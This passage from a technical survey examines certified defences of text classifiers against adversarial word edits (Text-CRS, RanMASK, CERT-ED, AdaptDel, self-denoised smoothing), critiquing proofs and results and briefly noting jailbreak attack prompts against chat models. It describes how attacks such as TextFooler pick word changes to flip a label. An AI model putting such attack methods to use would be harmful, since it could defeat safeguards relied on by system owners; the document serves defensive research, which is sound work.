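A radius in a learned space doesn't tell a user how many words an attacker may change. *Text-CRS* aims for a radius in units closer to words. For substitutions, it sorts each word's synonyms by cosine similarity and gives each one a place on a staircase. The probability of a synonym k steps from the original word is proportional to e^(−εk). (This ε is a setting of the noise and has no connection with the ε of WordDP.)

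The paper's example is the word "good". Its synonym "excellent" has a cosine similarity of 0.788 with it and is one step away, while "admirable" is less similar and is four steps away. The table gives each word's probability relative to that of keeping "good".

| Word | Steps | ε = 1 (the paper's example) | ε = 0.05 (medium noise in the experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| excellent | 1 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
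| admirable | 4 | 0.018 | 0.82 |

With the example's settings, "excellent" is 20 times as likely as "admirable". The experiments use a much flatter staircase, because they set ε to 5 divided by the number of synonyms (50, 100 or 250). At ε = 0.05 and 100 places, a word stays unchanged in about one copy in 20, compared with one in 100 under uniform sampling, and half of the draws come from the first 14 places.

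The proof measures an attack by K, the total number of steps it moves the words of the text. Moving one word by k steps changes its distance from any candidate by at most k steps, so each candidate's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(εk). These factors multiply over the words, which gives t = e^(εK) for a whole copy.

After the attack, the winner keeps a share of at least p_a/t, and the runner-up gets at most t·p_b. The winner is safe if p_a/t > t·p_b, which is WordDP's condition with t in place of e^ε. There is a second way to bound the winner's share. All the copies with other labels together had a share of 1 − p_a, which can grow to at most t(1 − p_a), so the winner keeps at least 1 − t(1 − p_a). Solving both conditions for K and taking the better one gives the radius:

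R_S = max{ (1/2ε) · ln(p_a/p_b), (1/ε) · ln(1/(1 − p_a + p_b)) }.

For ε = 0.05, p_a = 0.99 and p_b = 0.01, the first expression is 10 · ln 99 = 46 and the second is 20 · ln 50 = 78. The certificate therefore allows 78 similarity steps over the whole text. An attacker could use them to replace 78 words with their nearest synonyms, 15 words with their fifth-nearest, or three words with their twenty-sixth-nearest. Replacing a single word with the one 79 places down its list exceeds the radius.

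*Text-CRS* uses 100,000 votes per text, which limits the radius to about 178 steps at ε = 0.05 even if all the votes agree. The average IMDB review in its tests has 215 words, so an attacker who swaps every word in a review of that length for its nearest synonym exceeds any radius available at this noise level. SAFER either certifies a text against all combinations of listed synonyms or doesn't certify it at all.

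### When the edited word has its own list

The staircase proof compares two distributions over the same list, with the edited word's distribution starting K steps further along than the original word's. But the defender sees only the edited text. If the attacker replaces "good" with "excellent", the defender looks up the synonyms of "excellent" and ranks them by their similarity to that word. This list may contain different words from the list for "good", and may order the shared words differently.

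An example shows that the certificate can then fail. Suppose "good" and "excellent" have the same 100 words in their lists, and each is the other's nearest synonym. Of the other 98 words, 48 come next in the list for "good" and 50 come last. In the list for "excellent", the 50 come before the 48. The base classifier f labels the 50 words negative and everything else positive.

With ε = 0.05, "good" yields a positive copy 92.4% of the time, and the formula gives a certified radius of 37 steps. The attacker then replaces "good" with "excellent", a change of one step. The defender now samples from the list for "excellent", and 83.6% of the copies are negative, so the label of g changes well inside the certified radius.

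Real neighbours rarely disagree this much, and a trained network is unlikely to divide the vocabulary this way. But a certificate is supposed to hold for every base classifier that fits the votes, and this one doesn't. The theorem is correct for shifts along one fixed list, but an attacker submits words instead of such shifts.

SAFER avoids the problem because it counts how many candidates each pair of lists shares. Ye and colleagues assume only that the synonym relation is symmetric, so that if "excellent" is a synonym of "good", "good" is also a synonym of "excellent". The candidates in a list are equally likely, so their order doesn't matter. Symmetry is not enough for a ranked list, because "excellent" can be the nearest neighbour of "good" while "good" is only the tenth-nearest neighbour of "excellent", even though the cosine similarity of the two words is the same in both directions.

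One repair would be to use distances between the vectors instead of ranks. By the triangle inequality, replacing a word with one at distance d changes the distance to any candidate by at most d. If both words have the same candidates, each candidate's weight changes by a factor of at most e^(εd). The sum that normalises the weights can change by the same factor, so the bound becomes e^(2εd) and the radius is half as large for a given ε. Both words would still need the same pool of candidates, which would bring back SAFER's problem of large groups.

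### Noise for word order, insertion and deletion

For word order, Text-CRS shuffles the words within groups. The proof treats each word's position as a number to which the noise adds a uniform draw between −λ and λ. Moving one word by k positions removes a share k/2λ of the overlap, so total movement of K positions gives a D of at most K/2λ. The overlap condition, a lead of more than 2D, then yields the radius

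R_R = λ · (p_a − p_b).

With λ = 100 and a lead of 0.98, the certificate covers 98 positions of total movement. Swapping two neighbouring words uses up two of them. Moving the first word of a 200-word text to the end uses 398, since every other word also moves up by one. (The proof draws the noise separately for each word, so two words could land in the same position, which cannot happen in a real shuffle.)

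If the noise shuffles the whole text, the formula is far too conservative, because every starting order of the words produces the same copies with the same probabilities, and therefore the same vote. *Text-CRS* uses this when it combines complete shuffling with a second kind of noise to handle insertions and deletions.

An insertion pushes the later words back and, because the network takes a fixed number of words, pushes the last ones off the end. Text-CRS treats this as reordering the words and replacing the last vectors with those of the inserted words. It shuffles the text completely and adds Gaussian noise to all the word vectors. The radius for the replaced vectors, R_I, is again Cohen and colleagues' (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)). The certificate covers any inserted word whose vector is close enough to the one it replaces. To show what the radius means in practice, *Text-CRS* measures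 the distances from 65,713 words to their nearest neighbours. A radius of 0.2 for the recurrent network (an LSTM) covers about 7% of random choices among a word's three nearest neighbours. A radius of 2 for BERT covers about 53% of choices among the five nearest and 11% among the fifty nearest. The certificate will therefore usually not cover the insertion of an unrelated word.

For deletions, the noise blanks out each word with probability p, which is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 in the experiments, and again shuffles the text. The radius R_D is the largest number of deleted words δ up to which

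C(z, δ) ≤ p_a/p_b,

where C(z, δ) is the number of ways to choose δ words out of z. The theorem defines z as the largest number of blanks whose probability is at most p_b. For texts of ordinary length this is simply the number of words, n, because a completely blank copy is extremely unlikely. If all 100,000 votes agree, the certificate allows three deletions in a text of 43 words (the average for AG News) and one in a review of 215.

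This proof also has a gap. It accounts for how many words are blank, but a classifier's answer can also depend on which words are blank. Suppose the review is "This film was very funny", p = 0.1, and the classifier answers "positive" whenever it finds "funny". Then p_a is 0.9 and p_b is 0.1, and since C(5, 1) = 5 is less than 9, the formula certifies one deletion. The attacker deletes "funny", which is already at the end, so the word order doesn't change. The classifier now labels every copy negative. The formula doesn't give false certificates of this kind for long texts and the higher values of p in the experiments. Deleting one word can remove the winner's majority only if its lead was at most 1 − p, or 0.7 for p = 0.3, and a 43-word text needs a lead of more than 0.95 to get a certificate for even one deletion.

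Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, reject these certificates for a different reason. They write that the certified radius, counted in edits, is zero for any text of more than two words. The radius for word order gives the same result. Deleting the first of n words moves the blank to the end and every other word up by one, a total shift of 2(n − 1) positions. The radius is less than λ, which the theorem on deletions sets to n, so it is too small when n exceeds 2. The objection applies to the formula for the order radius. The complete shuffle makes word order irrelevant, so a better proof could ignore these shifts.

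### Certified accuracy against SAFER and CISS

*Text-CRS* compares the schemes on AG News, Amazon reviews with two labels, and IMDB, using 500 test texts from each. CISS has results only for BERT. The table gives certified accuracy against synonym substitution, in per cent, at the lowest and highest noise levels.

| Data and network | Text-CRS, low | SAFER, low | CISS, low | Text-CRS, high | SAFER, high | CISS, high |
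|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, LSTM | 88.8 | 86.4 | – | 87.0 | 83.2 | – |
| AG News, BERT | 92.8 | 92.0 | 85.6 | 91.2 | 87.2 | 85.6 |
| Amazon, LSTM | 82.6 | 82.8 | – | 83.6 | 80.2 | – |
| Amazon, BERT | 93.6 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.0 | 77.8 | – | 78.8 | 77.0 | – |
| IMDB, BERT | 89.6 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 75.8 | 84.0 |

Text-CRS leads in 16 of the 18 comparisons in its paper's table, including all six at medium noise, but the text of the paper claims a lead in all settings. SAFER is ahead by 0.2 points, or one review out of 500, on Amazon reviews with the LSTM at low noise, and CISS is ahead by 5.2 points on IMDB with BERT at high noise. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so many of the individual leads could be chance, though the overall pattern favours Text-CRS.

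The meaning of the lead is less clear, because the table gives no radius. The paper's procedure certifies an input whenever the lower bound on p_a exceeds one half. At ε = 0.05, a p_a of 0.524 gives a radius of one step, which allows the attacker to replace one word with its nearest synonym. SAFER's certificate, as Ye and colleagues define it, allows every word to change at once, so a scheme can have the higher certified accuracy in this table and still protect against far fewer edits.

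The other operations had no earlier certificate to compare with. Across data sets, networks and noise levels, certified accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 95.6% for reordering, 71.4% to 94.4% for insertion and 84.8% to 94.6% for deletion. The lowest figures for insertion come from the LSTM at high noise.

*Text-CRS* also tests the schemes on texts with which five published attacks had fooled an undefended network. Its certified accuracy averaged 81.7% over the five, which the abstract calls a 64% improvement over earlier work. The 64% counts SAFER as 0% on the four attacks that insert, delete or reorder words, because SAFER has no certificate for them. On the one attack SAFER covers, the two methods average 88.0% and 86.5%. SAFER still gave considerable protection on the other four, where its ordinary, uncertified accuracy averaged between 66.8% and 80.0%.

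### What the noise takes for granted about labels

The staircase makes near neighbours more common in the copies, which helps only if near neighbours have similar meanings. If the vectors placed "cheaper" next to "expensive", the noise would be more likely to swap one for the other. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds that the cosine similarity of word vectors cannot easily detect some types of invalid substitution. The threat set depends on the same measure, so under a certificate for 78 steps, a move to the nearest neighbour counts as the smallest possible change, even if that neighbour is an antonym.

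Shuffling assumes that the label doesn't depend on word order. On these data sets, the evidence supports this assumption for the noise. BERT trained and tested on completely shuffled IMDB reviews reached 91.99% accuracy, against 91.52% for ordinary BERT on ordinary reviews. A long review usually contains enough favourable or unfavourable words to make its label clear in any order. The assumption is much riskier for the threat set. "The film is good, not bad" and "The film is bad, not good" contain the same words, and exchanging "good" and "bad" moves them a total of only four positions. After a complete shuffle, g has to give both sentences the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

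Blanking out words raises a similar problem. BERT still labelled 90.55% of IMDB reviews correctly with 70% of the words missing, so the remaining words usually show whether the reviewer liked the film. But a certificate for one deletion also covers removing "not" from "This film was not funny", which reverses its meaning. In the Text-CRS tests, ChatGPT judged 73% of the successful attacks to be similar in meaning to the original texts.

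With Gaussian noise, the altered copy is a set of vectors that correspond to no words, so nobody can read it and say whether the original label is still correct. The defender can only assume that the label can still be inferred, and test this by training a network on the noisy vectors. The result depends on the training as well as on the noise. On IMDB with σ = 1.5, BERT at first reached only 50% accuracy, no better than guessing between two labels. Accuracy rose to 84% when training started from a network already trained on weaker noise, so the noisy vectors did contain information about the label.

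## RanMASK, CERT-ED and AdaptDel: removing words instead of replacing them

The substitution certificates described so far cover only words that the defender's synonym lists or word vectors allow. A defender can avoid this limit by removing words instead of replacing them. A word hidden by the noise can't affect the vote, whether the attacker swapped it for a synonym, misspelt it or typed random letters. The threat set then contains every text that differs from the original in at most d words, so it needs no table of allowed substitutions.

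Removing words also changes what the noise has to preserve. A copy only has to keep enough words for the base classifier f to recover the label, even if the meaning is lost. If a copy of a forty-word news story keeps only "striker", "the", "injury" and "Sunday", a reader can guess that the story is about sport but can't tell what happened.

The idea comes from image classification, where Levine and Feizi proposed *random ablation* in 2020. It drops most of the pixels from each copy of a picture. If an attacker has altered only a few pixels, most copies contain none of the altered pixels and are identical to copies made from the clean picture.

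### RanMASK: hiding most of the words

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapt random ablation to text and call the scheme RanMASK. For a text of h words, the defender picks k positions at random, keeps the words there and replaces every other word with a mask symbol. The share of hidden words is the *masking rate*. BERT and its close relative RoBERTa met the same symbol in pretraining, when they learned to guess hidden words from the surrounding text, so they already have some practice with gaps. (Later schemes let a language model fill the gaps before classification.)

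Suppose the attacker changes d words. If the noise hides all of them, nobody can tell whether the copy came from the original or the edited text. There are C(h, k) ways to choose the k words to keep, and C(h−d, k) of them avoid every changed position. The overlap is the second number divided by the first, which leaves

Δ = 1 − C(h−d, k) / C(h, k).

A copy that keeps a changed word can come from only one of the two texts, so Δ is exactly the distance D of the overlap argument. It depends only on the number of words changed, d, and not on which words the attacker changes or what replaces them. There is therefore no need to search for the least favourable synonym at each position, as SAFER must.

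If four words of a 40-word text are kept and five are changed, the four kept words can be chosen in 91,390 ways, and 52,360 of these avoid all five changes. The overlap is therefore 0.573 and Δ is 0.427, so the top class needs more than 92.7% of all possible copies. With six changes, it needs 99.3%. With seven, Δ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

### The factor β and the attacker's choice of words

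Zeng and colleagues try to lower this requirement. The winning class can only lose copies that it had won in the first place. Let β be its share of the votes among copies that keep at least one changed word. The attack then costs the class at most βΔ, and the certificate holds if

p − βΔ > ½,

where p is the class's share of all copies. Levine and Feizi's certificate corresponds to β = 1, the most cautious value.

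This bound is correct for a fixed set of changed positions, but β depends on the positions, and the attacker chooses them. Zeng and colleagues estimate β by averaging over random positions. The average is almost the same as p, so they use p in place of β in all their certificates. In the forty-word example, the condition becomes p · 0.573 > ½, which lowers the required p from 92.7% to 87.3%.

The average closely matches p because the two are mathematically equal for any classifier. Every copy keeps the same number of words, so every copy is equally likely to contain at least one of d randomly chosen positions, which makes β equal p when averaged over all choices of positions. The match provides no information about the worst choice. An attacker will prefer the words that indicate the label, and β can be close to 1 for those positions because f tends to be right when it sees one of them.

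A small example shows that the certificate can then be wrong. The review is "This film was warm and funny", and each copy keeps two of the six words, which gives 15 possible copies. Suppose f labels 12 of them positive, namely all five that contain "funny" and seven of the other ten. For one changed word, Δ is 5/15, so with β set to p the required vote share is 75%. The actual share is 80%, so RanMASK issues a certificate. The attacker replaces "funny" with "droll", and f labels all five copies containing "droll" negative. Only seven of the 15 copies remain positive, so g labels the review negative. With the correct β of 1, the required share would have been 83.3%, and the defender would have abstained.

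In the forty-word case, a vote share between 87.3% and 92.7% means that five changes at random positions cannot overturn the vote on average, but an attack on five well-chosen words might still succeed.

### Certified medians and the masking rate

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK with RoBERTa on AG News and on SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. They used 1,000 test texts from each and 5,000 votes per certificate, at 95% confidence. Their main measure is the median number of changes certified. A misclassified text ranks below every certified one, so a median of five means that at least half of the test texts are correctly classified and certified for five changes.

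| Masking rate | AG News: accuracy (%) | AG News: reported median | SST-2: accuracy (%) | SST-2: reported median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |

The best reported medians are five words on AG News and two on SST-2, but both appear to be one too high. The procedure Zeng and colleagues print raises d until the condition fails and then returns that d, which is the first number of changes it could not certify. The table gives further evidence at a masking rate of 40%, where it reports a median of one on both data sets. A changed word survives in about 60% of the copies at that rate, so Δ is about 0.6 and no vote can certify even one change.

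Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK as a baseline for their own scheme, CERT-ED, and obtained medians of 2, 4 and 4 words on AG News at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, compared with the original figures of 3, 5 and 5. The true medians are therefore probably four words on AG News and one on SST-2, even before any correction for β.

A higher masking rate hides more of the attacker's changes but also more of the evidence for the label. With 90% of words masked, the vote still labels 91% of AG News stories correctly, because a story usually contains many words that point to its subject. The sentiment of a short sentence may depend on only one or two words, and Zeng and colleagues could not train a usable classifier on SST-2 at 90% masking. In their example, a sentence's only positive word is "love". For the vote to follow that word, it must stay visible in more than half of the copies, which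 requires a masking rate below one half, but a certificate for even one change requires a rate above one half.

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies random masking to search ranking and reports certifying over 20% of the top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their content. However, its theorem divides the permitted gain from an attack by the number of ways to choose the kept words. The derivation doesn't justify this division, which makes certificates far too easy to obtain.

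### What attacks on the vote can and cannot show

RanMASK also improves accuracy under actual attacks. TextFooler, which replaces words with others that have similar word vectors, cut RoBERTa's accuracy on AG News to 15.8%. With RanMASK at 90% masking, accuracy under the same attack was 55.1%. Against DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters, RanMASK raised accuracy from 33.0% to 57.5%.

Part of this protection comes from counting votes across the copies. Attacks such as TextFooler try small changes and keep those that lower the classifier's score for the correct label. When nearly all the copies vote the same way, changing a single word often leaves the count unchanged, so the attack has no basis for choosing its next change. Zeng and colleagues demonstrate this with a masking rate of 5%, which is far too low for any certificate. With BERT as the base classifier, accuracy under TextFooler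 was 68.6% when the defender counted votes. It fell to 13.2% when the defender averaged the numerical scores instead, which exposed the effect of small changes to the attack.

The choice between votes and averaged scores also reverses the comparison with SAFER. Under TextFooler, SAFER with votes kept 78.6% accuracy, against 51.9% for RanMASK at 90% masking. With averaged scores, SAFER kept 26.1% and RanMASK 47.3%. A better search might find the attacks that voting hides, so Zeng and colleagues recommend averaged scores for testing defences. They still expect votes to help in deployed systems.

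A variant of RanMASK masks the words to which a language model assigns low probability, since an attacker's substitutes often fit the context badly. On SST-2 this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%. The formula for Δ doesn't apply to this variant, because the choice of words to mask depends on the text, so the attacker can influence it.

### CERT-ED: deleting words and closing the gaps

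RanMASK's certificate doesn't cover the insertion of even a single word. Every masked copy of a 41-word text has 41 positions, so it can't match any copy of a 40-word text, and the overlap is zero. CERT-ED deletes words instead and closes the gaps, so copies of texts with different lengths can be identical.

CERT-ED deletes each word independently with probability ρ, the *deletion rate*, and leaves the remaining words in order. The certificate covers every text within *edit distance* r of the original, meaning every text that can be produced from it by at most r word insertions, deletions and substitutions. Huang and colleagues had earlier used this noise to detect malicious software, a task with two classes, and CERT-ED extends the proof to any number of classes.

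Suppose first that the attacker substitutes r words. With probability ρ^r the noise deletes all of them, and what remains has the same distribution under both texts. The overlap is therefore at least ρ^r, and D is at most 1 − ρ^r. Let L be the lead of the top class over the runner-up. The overlap condition L > 2D then gives the certified radius

r = log(1 − L/2) / log ρ, rounded down.

The bounds for insertions and deletions are larger. Let ρ = 0.9, and suppose f labels 95% of the copies correctly in a two-class task, so that L = 0.9. The formula allows five substitutions, but if the attacker only inserts words, the certificate covers six. The noise deletes all six inserted words in 53.1% of the copies, and f labels 95% of these correctly, as it does for the original. These correctly labelled copies alone make up 50.5% of the vote.

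If the attacker only removes words, the same vote certifies 21 removals. The copies of the shortened text are the copies of the original from which the noise has deleted the same 21 words, and these make up 10.9% of all copies of the original. Only 5% of all copies have the wrong label, so even if all of them fall into this group, the correct label still has a majority there.

An attacker may combine all three operations, but substitutions do the most damage per edit, so the first formula holds for every mixture. It also limits the number of edits that can be certified, regardless of the text's length. Even with a unanimous vote, ρ^r must stay above one half, which allows three edits at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%.

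Huang and colleagues compared the two schemes on five data sets, with RoBERTa as the base classifier and 4,000 votes per certificate. Besides AG News and IMDB, they used SpamAssassin (spam and non-spam emails), LUN (unreliable news) and SatNews (satirical news). The table shows the results when each scheme removes 90% of the words.

| Data | Average words | RanMASK: accuracy (%) | RanMASK: median radius | CERT-ED: accuracy (%) | CERT-ED: median radius |
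|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 92.43 | 4 | 91.72 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 86.87 | 2 | 88.26 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 97.65 | 6 | 97.81 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 97.91 | 6 | 98.28 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 92.09 | 4 | 93.18 | 5 |

RanMASK's radius counts only substitutions, so an equal radius for CERT-ED covers more texts. CERT-ED is at least as good on the four data sets with long texts and slightly worse on AG News. Huang and colleagues suggest that masks help with short texts because they preserve word positions and text length, but that hundreds of masks in a long text may confuse the network. On SpamAssassin and LUN, both schemes reach the ceiling of six, so the median radius there could be larger if the noise removed more words. Raising the deletion rate to 95% gives CERT-ED a median radius of 10 on both data sets. CERT-ED also ran about three times as fast as RanMASK because its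 copies are shorter.

Huang and colleagues compare the certificates directly by counting the texts that each one covers, with any of 50,265 vocabulary items allowed at each changed position. On SatNews, CERT-ED covers up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK at the same accuracy. A gain of 10¹⁰ amounts to only one or two more permitted edits, because each additional edit in an article of 385 words multiplies the count by several million.

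In tests against three actual attacks that change words or characters, CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK on all five data sets, by up to 9.3 points. Results were mixed for two attacks that can also insert words, although only CERT-ED has a certificate for insertions. Under one of them, Clare, accuracy on AG News was 67.9% for CERT-ED and 77.3% for RanMASK. The comparison was unequal because each attack had a fixed time limit and CERT-ED, the faster scheme, answered more queries (an average of 8,891 per text, against 4,253 for RanMASK).

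### AdaptDel: a deletion rate that depends on length

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. At 90%, a ten-word message keeps one word on average, while an article of 1,000 words keeps 100 and could probably spare most of them. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with the number of words n:

deletion rate = max(ρ_min, 1 − m/n).

Here ρ_min is the lowest deletion rate allowed, and m is the number of words that a text of average length would keep at that rate. Texts shorter than average get the minimum rate, and longer ones keep about m words. On IMDB, with ρ_min = 0.9, m is 23. A 1,000-word review then has a deletion rate of 97.7%, which raises the maximum number of certified substitutions from 6 to 29.

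The proof has to deal with a new difficulty. An attacker who inserts or removes words changes the length of the text, which changes the deletion rate. The same copy can then have different probabilities under the two texts even if it contains none of the edited words. The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on how many words the copy keeps, so Huang and colleagues group the copies by that number. They then look for the worst classifier that fits the observed vote. It gives the correct label first to the copies that lose the most probability under the attack, and continues until it has used up the winning class's share. (This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited capacity with items of different weight and value.)

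The resulting bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and the number of words they share in the same order. The defender can therefore check each split of r edits into insertions, deletions and substitutions without listing the edited texts. The defender increases the radius r until one of the splits fails the test.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups the training texts by length. For each group, it searches for the number of words to keep that gives the largest radius at which certified accuracy stays above a target, 75% on most of the data sets. The table compares both versions with CERT-ED, using a deletion rate of 90% for CERT-ED and a minimum deletion rate of 90% for AdaptDel. Accuracy is low on the Yelp reviews because they have five possible labels.

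| Data | CERT-ED: accuracy (%) | CERT-ED: mean radius | AdaptDel: accuracy (%) | AdaptDel: mean radius | AdaptDel+: accuracy (%) | AdaptDel+: mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.57 | 0.75 | 56.98 | 0.99 | 56.22 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.26 | 2.35 | 87.99 | 2.86 | 88.06 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.81 | 5.03 | 97.73 | 6.25 | 96.93 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.20 | 4.94 | 97.88 | 5.65 | 95.09 | 10.69 |

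AdaptDel increases the mean radius by 14% to 32% with little loss of accuracy, mostly on the longest texts. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the mean radius on SpamAssassin and LUN but increases it by almost nothing on Yelp, and it loses three points of accuracy on LUN.

The abstract of *AdaptDel* reports that its certificates cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts in the median. On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel+ covers about 10⁷³ texts and CERT-ED about 10³⁹. Most of this difference comes from deleting more words, which a fixed rate can also do. In the earlier CERT-ED experiments, a fixed rate of 95% already gave a median of 10⁶⁷ on SpamAssassin, with an accuracy of 97.81%. The remaining gap of six orders of magnitude corresponds to about one edit. The comparison on LUN gives almost the same result. Adapting the rate to the length helps, particularly with long texts, but it accounts for much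 less than the full gain reported in the abstract.

### Edits that reverse the label

The certificates in this section don't depend on the meaning of the changed words, so they also cover edits that reverse the correct label. Substituting the single word "not" for "very" turns "This film was very funny" into "This film was not funny". If g is certified for one change at the first sentence, it must give the second sentence the same label.

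Zeng and colleagues address this in their definition of an attack. An altered text doesn't count as an adversarial example if human annotators give it a different label from the original or can't decide on a label. They accordingly mention a limit on the difference in meaning between the two texts in their theorem, but they never use it in the proof. The preprint of the same title (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives the same bound without the limit. The definition excludes "This film was not funny" as an attack, but g still labels it positive.

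The rule does make one reading of the results valid. If the certificates are valid, a certified accuracy of 60% at four changes means that, up to sampling error, g keeps at least 60% accuracy against any attacker who changes up to four words and preserves the label. The texts this attacker may use are a subset of those the proof covers, so the lower bound still holds.

When an edit within the radius changes the label of a correctly classified review, g misclassifies the edited text, as in the earlier case of "laughable". Someone who learns that their text lies within the radius of a certified review therefore can't conclude that g classifies it correctly. They would also need to know whether the edit preserved the label, and if they knew that, they would have little need for the classifier.

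Such texts need not come from an attacker. "This film was not funny" is an ordinary review and could appear in the same test set as its favourable counterpart. If g labels both correctly, neither can have a certificate for one change. A larger certified radius can therefore be a sign that the classifier ignores small but decisive differences. The count of covered texts has the same weakness, because each reversed review it includes increases the classifier's measured robustness.

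How often this matters depends on the task. CERT-ED notes that sentiment may rest on a single adjective, while detecting fake news usually draws on evidence from the whole text. Its results fit this explanation. IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails have nearly the same average length, but at a deletion rate of 90% the median radius is two for the reviews and six for the emails. At 99%, it is six for the reviews, with accuracy down to 68%, and 25 for the emails, with accuracy down to 84%.

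Changing a few words can change the correct label of a short text, even when the label is a topic. One of Zeng and colleagues' examples is the headline "Season grades for every college football team". Replacing its last three words with "listed software company" changes its topic from sport to business. Three changes in a 400-word article would seldom have this effect. The AdaptDel paper calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning, and the number of edits alone is a poor guide to whether the label is still correct.

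The noise itself can also mislead, though masking is less prone to this than deletion. Masking "not" in "This film was not funny" shows that a word is missing, but deleting it leaves "This film was funny", a complete sentence with the opposite meaning, which f is then trained to classify as a negative review. Such sentences are rare at high deletion rates, because most copies are only fragments. The vote can still be correct despite some misleading copies, but each one narrows the lead that the certificate needs.

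## Self-denoised smoothing, MaskPure and CluCERT: letting a model rewrite the noise

RanMASK and CERT-ED both train the base classifier on texts with most of their words missing. Someone who uses a large language model through a provider's interface usually can't retrain it, and without such training these models cope badly with masked text. Unlike BERT, most of them never met the mask symbol in pretraining, because they learned only to continue a text from left to right. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, point out that deleting the words causes a different problem: it changes the distances between the remaining words, which the model uses to keep track of their order. Their own remedy leaves every word in place, stops the model from attending to the hidden ones, and retrains it on such inputs. (Their certificates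 are unreliable. With an overlap of ρ, the printed theorem requires a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ, but its proof arrives at 2 − 2ρ. At an overlap of one half, the printed condition would accept any lead at all.)

A defender who can't retrain the model can ask it to fill in the masked words first, so that it classifies an ordinary sentence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, and Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*. The defender masks random words, as in RanMASK, then gives the language model the masked text, an instruction to replace each mask with a suitable word, and sometimes a few worked examples. The model might turn "This [MASK] was very funny" into "This show was very funny". In a second request,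 the defender asks the same model to classify the completed sentence, then counts the votes as usual.

Filling the gaps makes the text easier for the model to handle. When Ji and colleagues masked 30% of the words in a set of attack prompts, the chatbot Vicuna responded to 14% of the prompts by saying it couldn't understand the request. This no longer happened after Vicuna filled the gaps itself.

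### What the rewriter may see

The certificate still holds after rewriting, provided that the rewriter receives only the noised text. The rewriter can then be treated as part of the base classifier, and the overlap argument holds for every base classifier.

To prove this, let z be a masked copy and let q_c(z) be the probability that the rewriter and the classifier together turn z into the label c. If both always give the same output for the same input, q_c(z) is 0 or 1. If the rewriter picks its words at random, q_c(z) can lie anywhere in between. The vote share of class c on the text x is

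p_c(x) = Σ P(z | x) · q_c(z), summed over all masked copies z.

For an edited text x′, the probabilities P(z | x′) are different but q_c(z) is the same, because the rewriter can't tell which text z came from. Subtracting the two sums gives

p_c(x) − p_c(x′) = Σ (P(z | x) − P(z | x′)) · q_c(z).

Since q_c(z) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is largest when q_c(z) is 1 for every copy that is more likely under x and 0 for all others. The difference then equals D, so the old condition still holds with the same D as in RanMASK.

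The rewriter can be any size and make any number of mistakes. It can also be given information that doesn't depend on the submitted text, such as instructions and fixed examples. But if it is given any other information about the submitted text, q_c(z) may differ between x and x′, and the subtraction no longer works.

The proof also implies that rewriting doesn't improve the overlap that the certificate uses, so it can enlarge the radius only by raising the predicted class's share of the votes. It also can't recover evidence that the mask has hidden. If the masked copy is "This film was [MASK]", the model may write "great" or "terrible". Either sentence reads naturally, so the classifier will label the model's guess with nothing in the sentence to show that it is a guess.

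### Where self-denoising helps

Ji and colleagues tested the scheme on SST-2 and AG News with Alpaca, an early open model trained to follow instructions. They report higher certified accuracy than RanMASK at every level of editing. For changes to 5% of the words, the gain was 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These appear to be relative gains, like the paper's other comparisons.

The scheme achieves these gains in effect by deleting words, much as CERT-ED does, rather than by rewriting them. At masking rates of 70% or more, the program removes the mask symbols instead of filling them in, because guesses based on so few words often change the meaning. For changes to 5% of the words, the best masking rates on the validation data were 70% on SST-2 and 80% on AG News, so the masked words were deleted on both datasets.

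Rewriting seems to have helped certify hardly any word changes. In the settings where Alpaca filled the gaps, the best masking rates were between 20% and 50%, too low for any vote to certify even one changed word. These low rates were best only for the smallest amounts of editing, up to 4% of the words on SST-2 and 2% on AG News. That is less than one word in an SST-2 sentence of fewer than 25 words or an AG News story of fewer than 50. For such texts the certificate allows no changes, and the certified accuracy mostly measures how well the model classifies unedited texts.

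Rewriting did help against actual attacks, for which Ji and colleagues masked only 5% of the words. On AG News, accuracy under DeepWordBug was 70.0% with self-denoising, 58.0% with RanMASK and 58.5% with no defence. Under TextBugger, which combines misspellings with word replacements, the figures were 66.0%, 53.0% and 50.5% respectively. With 200 test texts, gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Masking 5% of a 40-word story hides only two words, so part of the gain may have come from Alpaca correcting unmasked misspellings as well as filling in the masks, but the experiments don't separate the two effects.

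### MaskPure: a filler trained on the same kind of text

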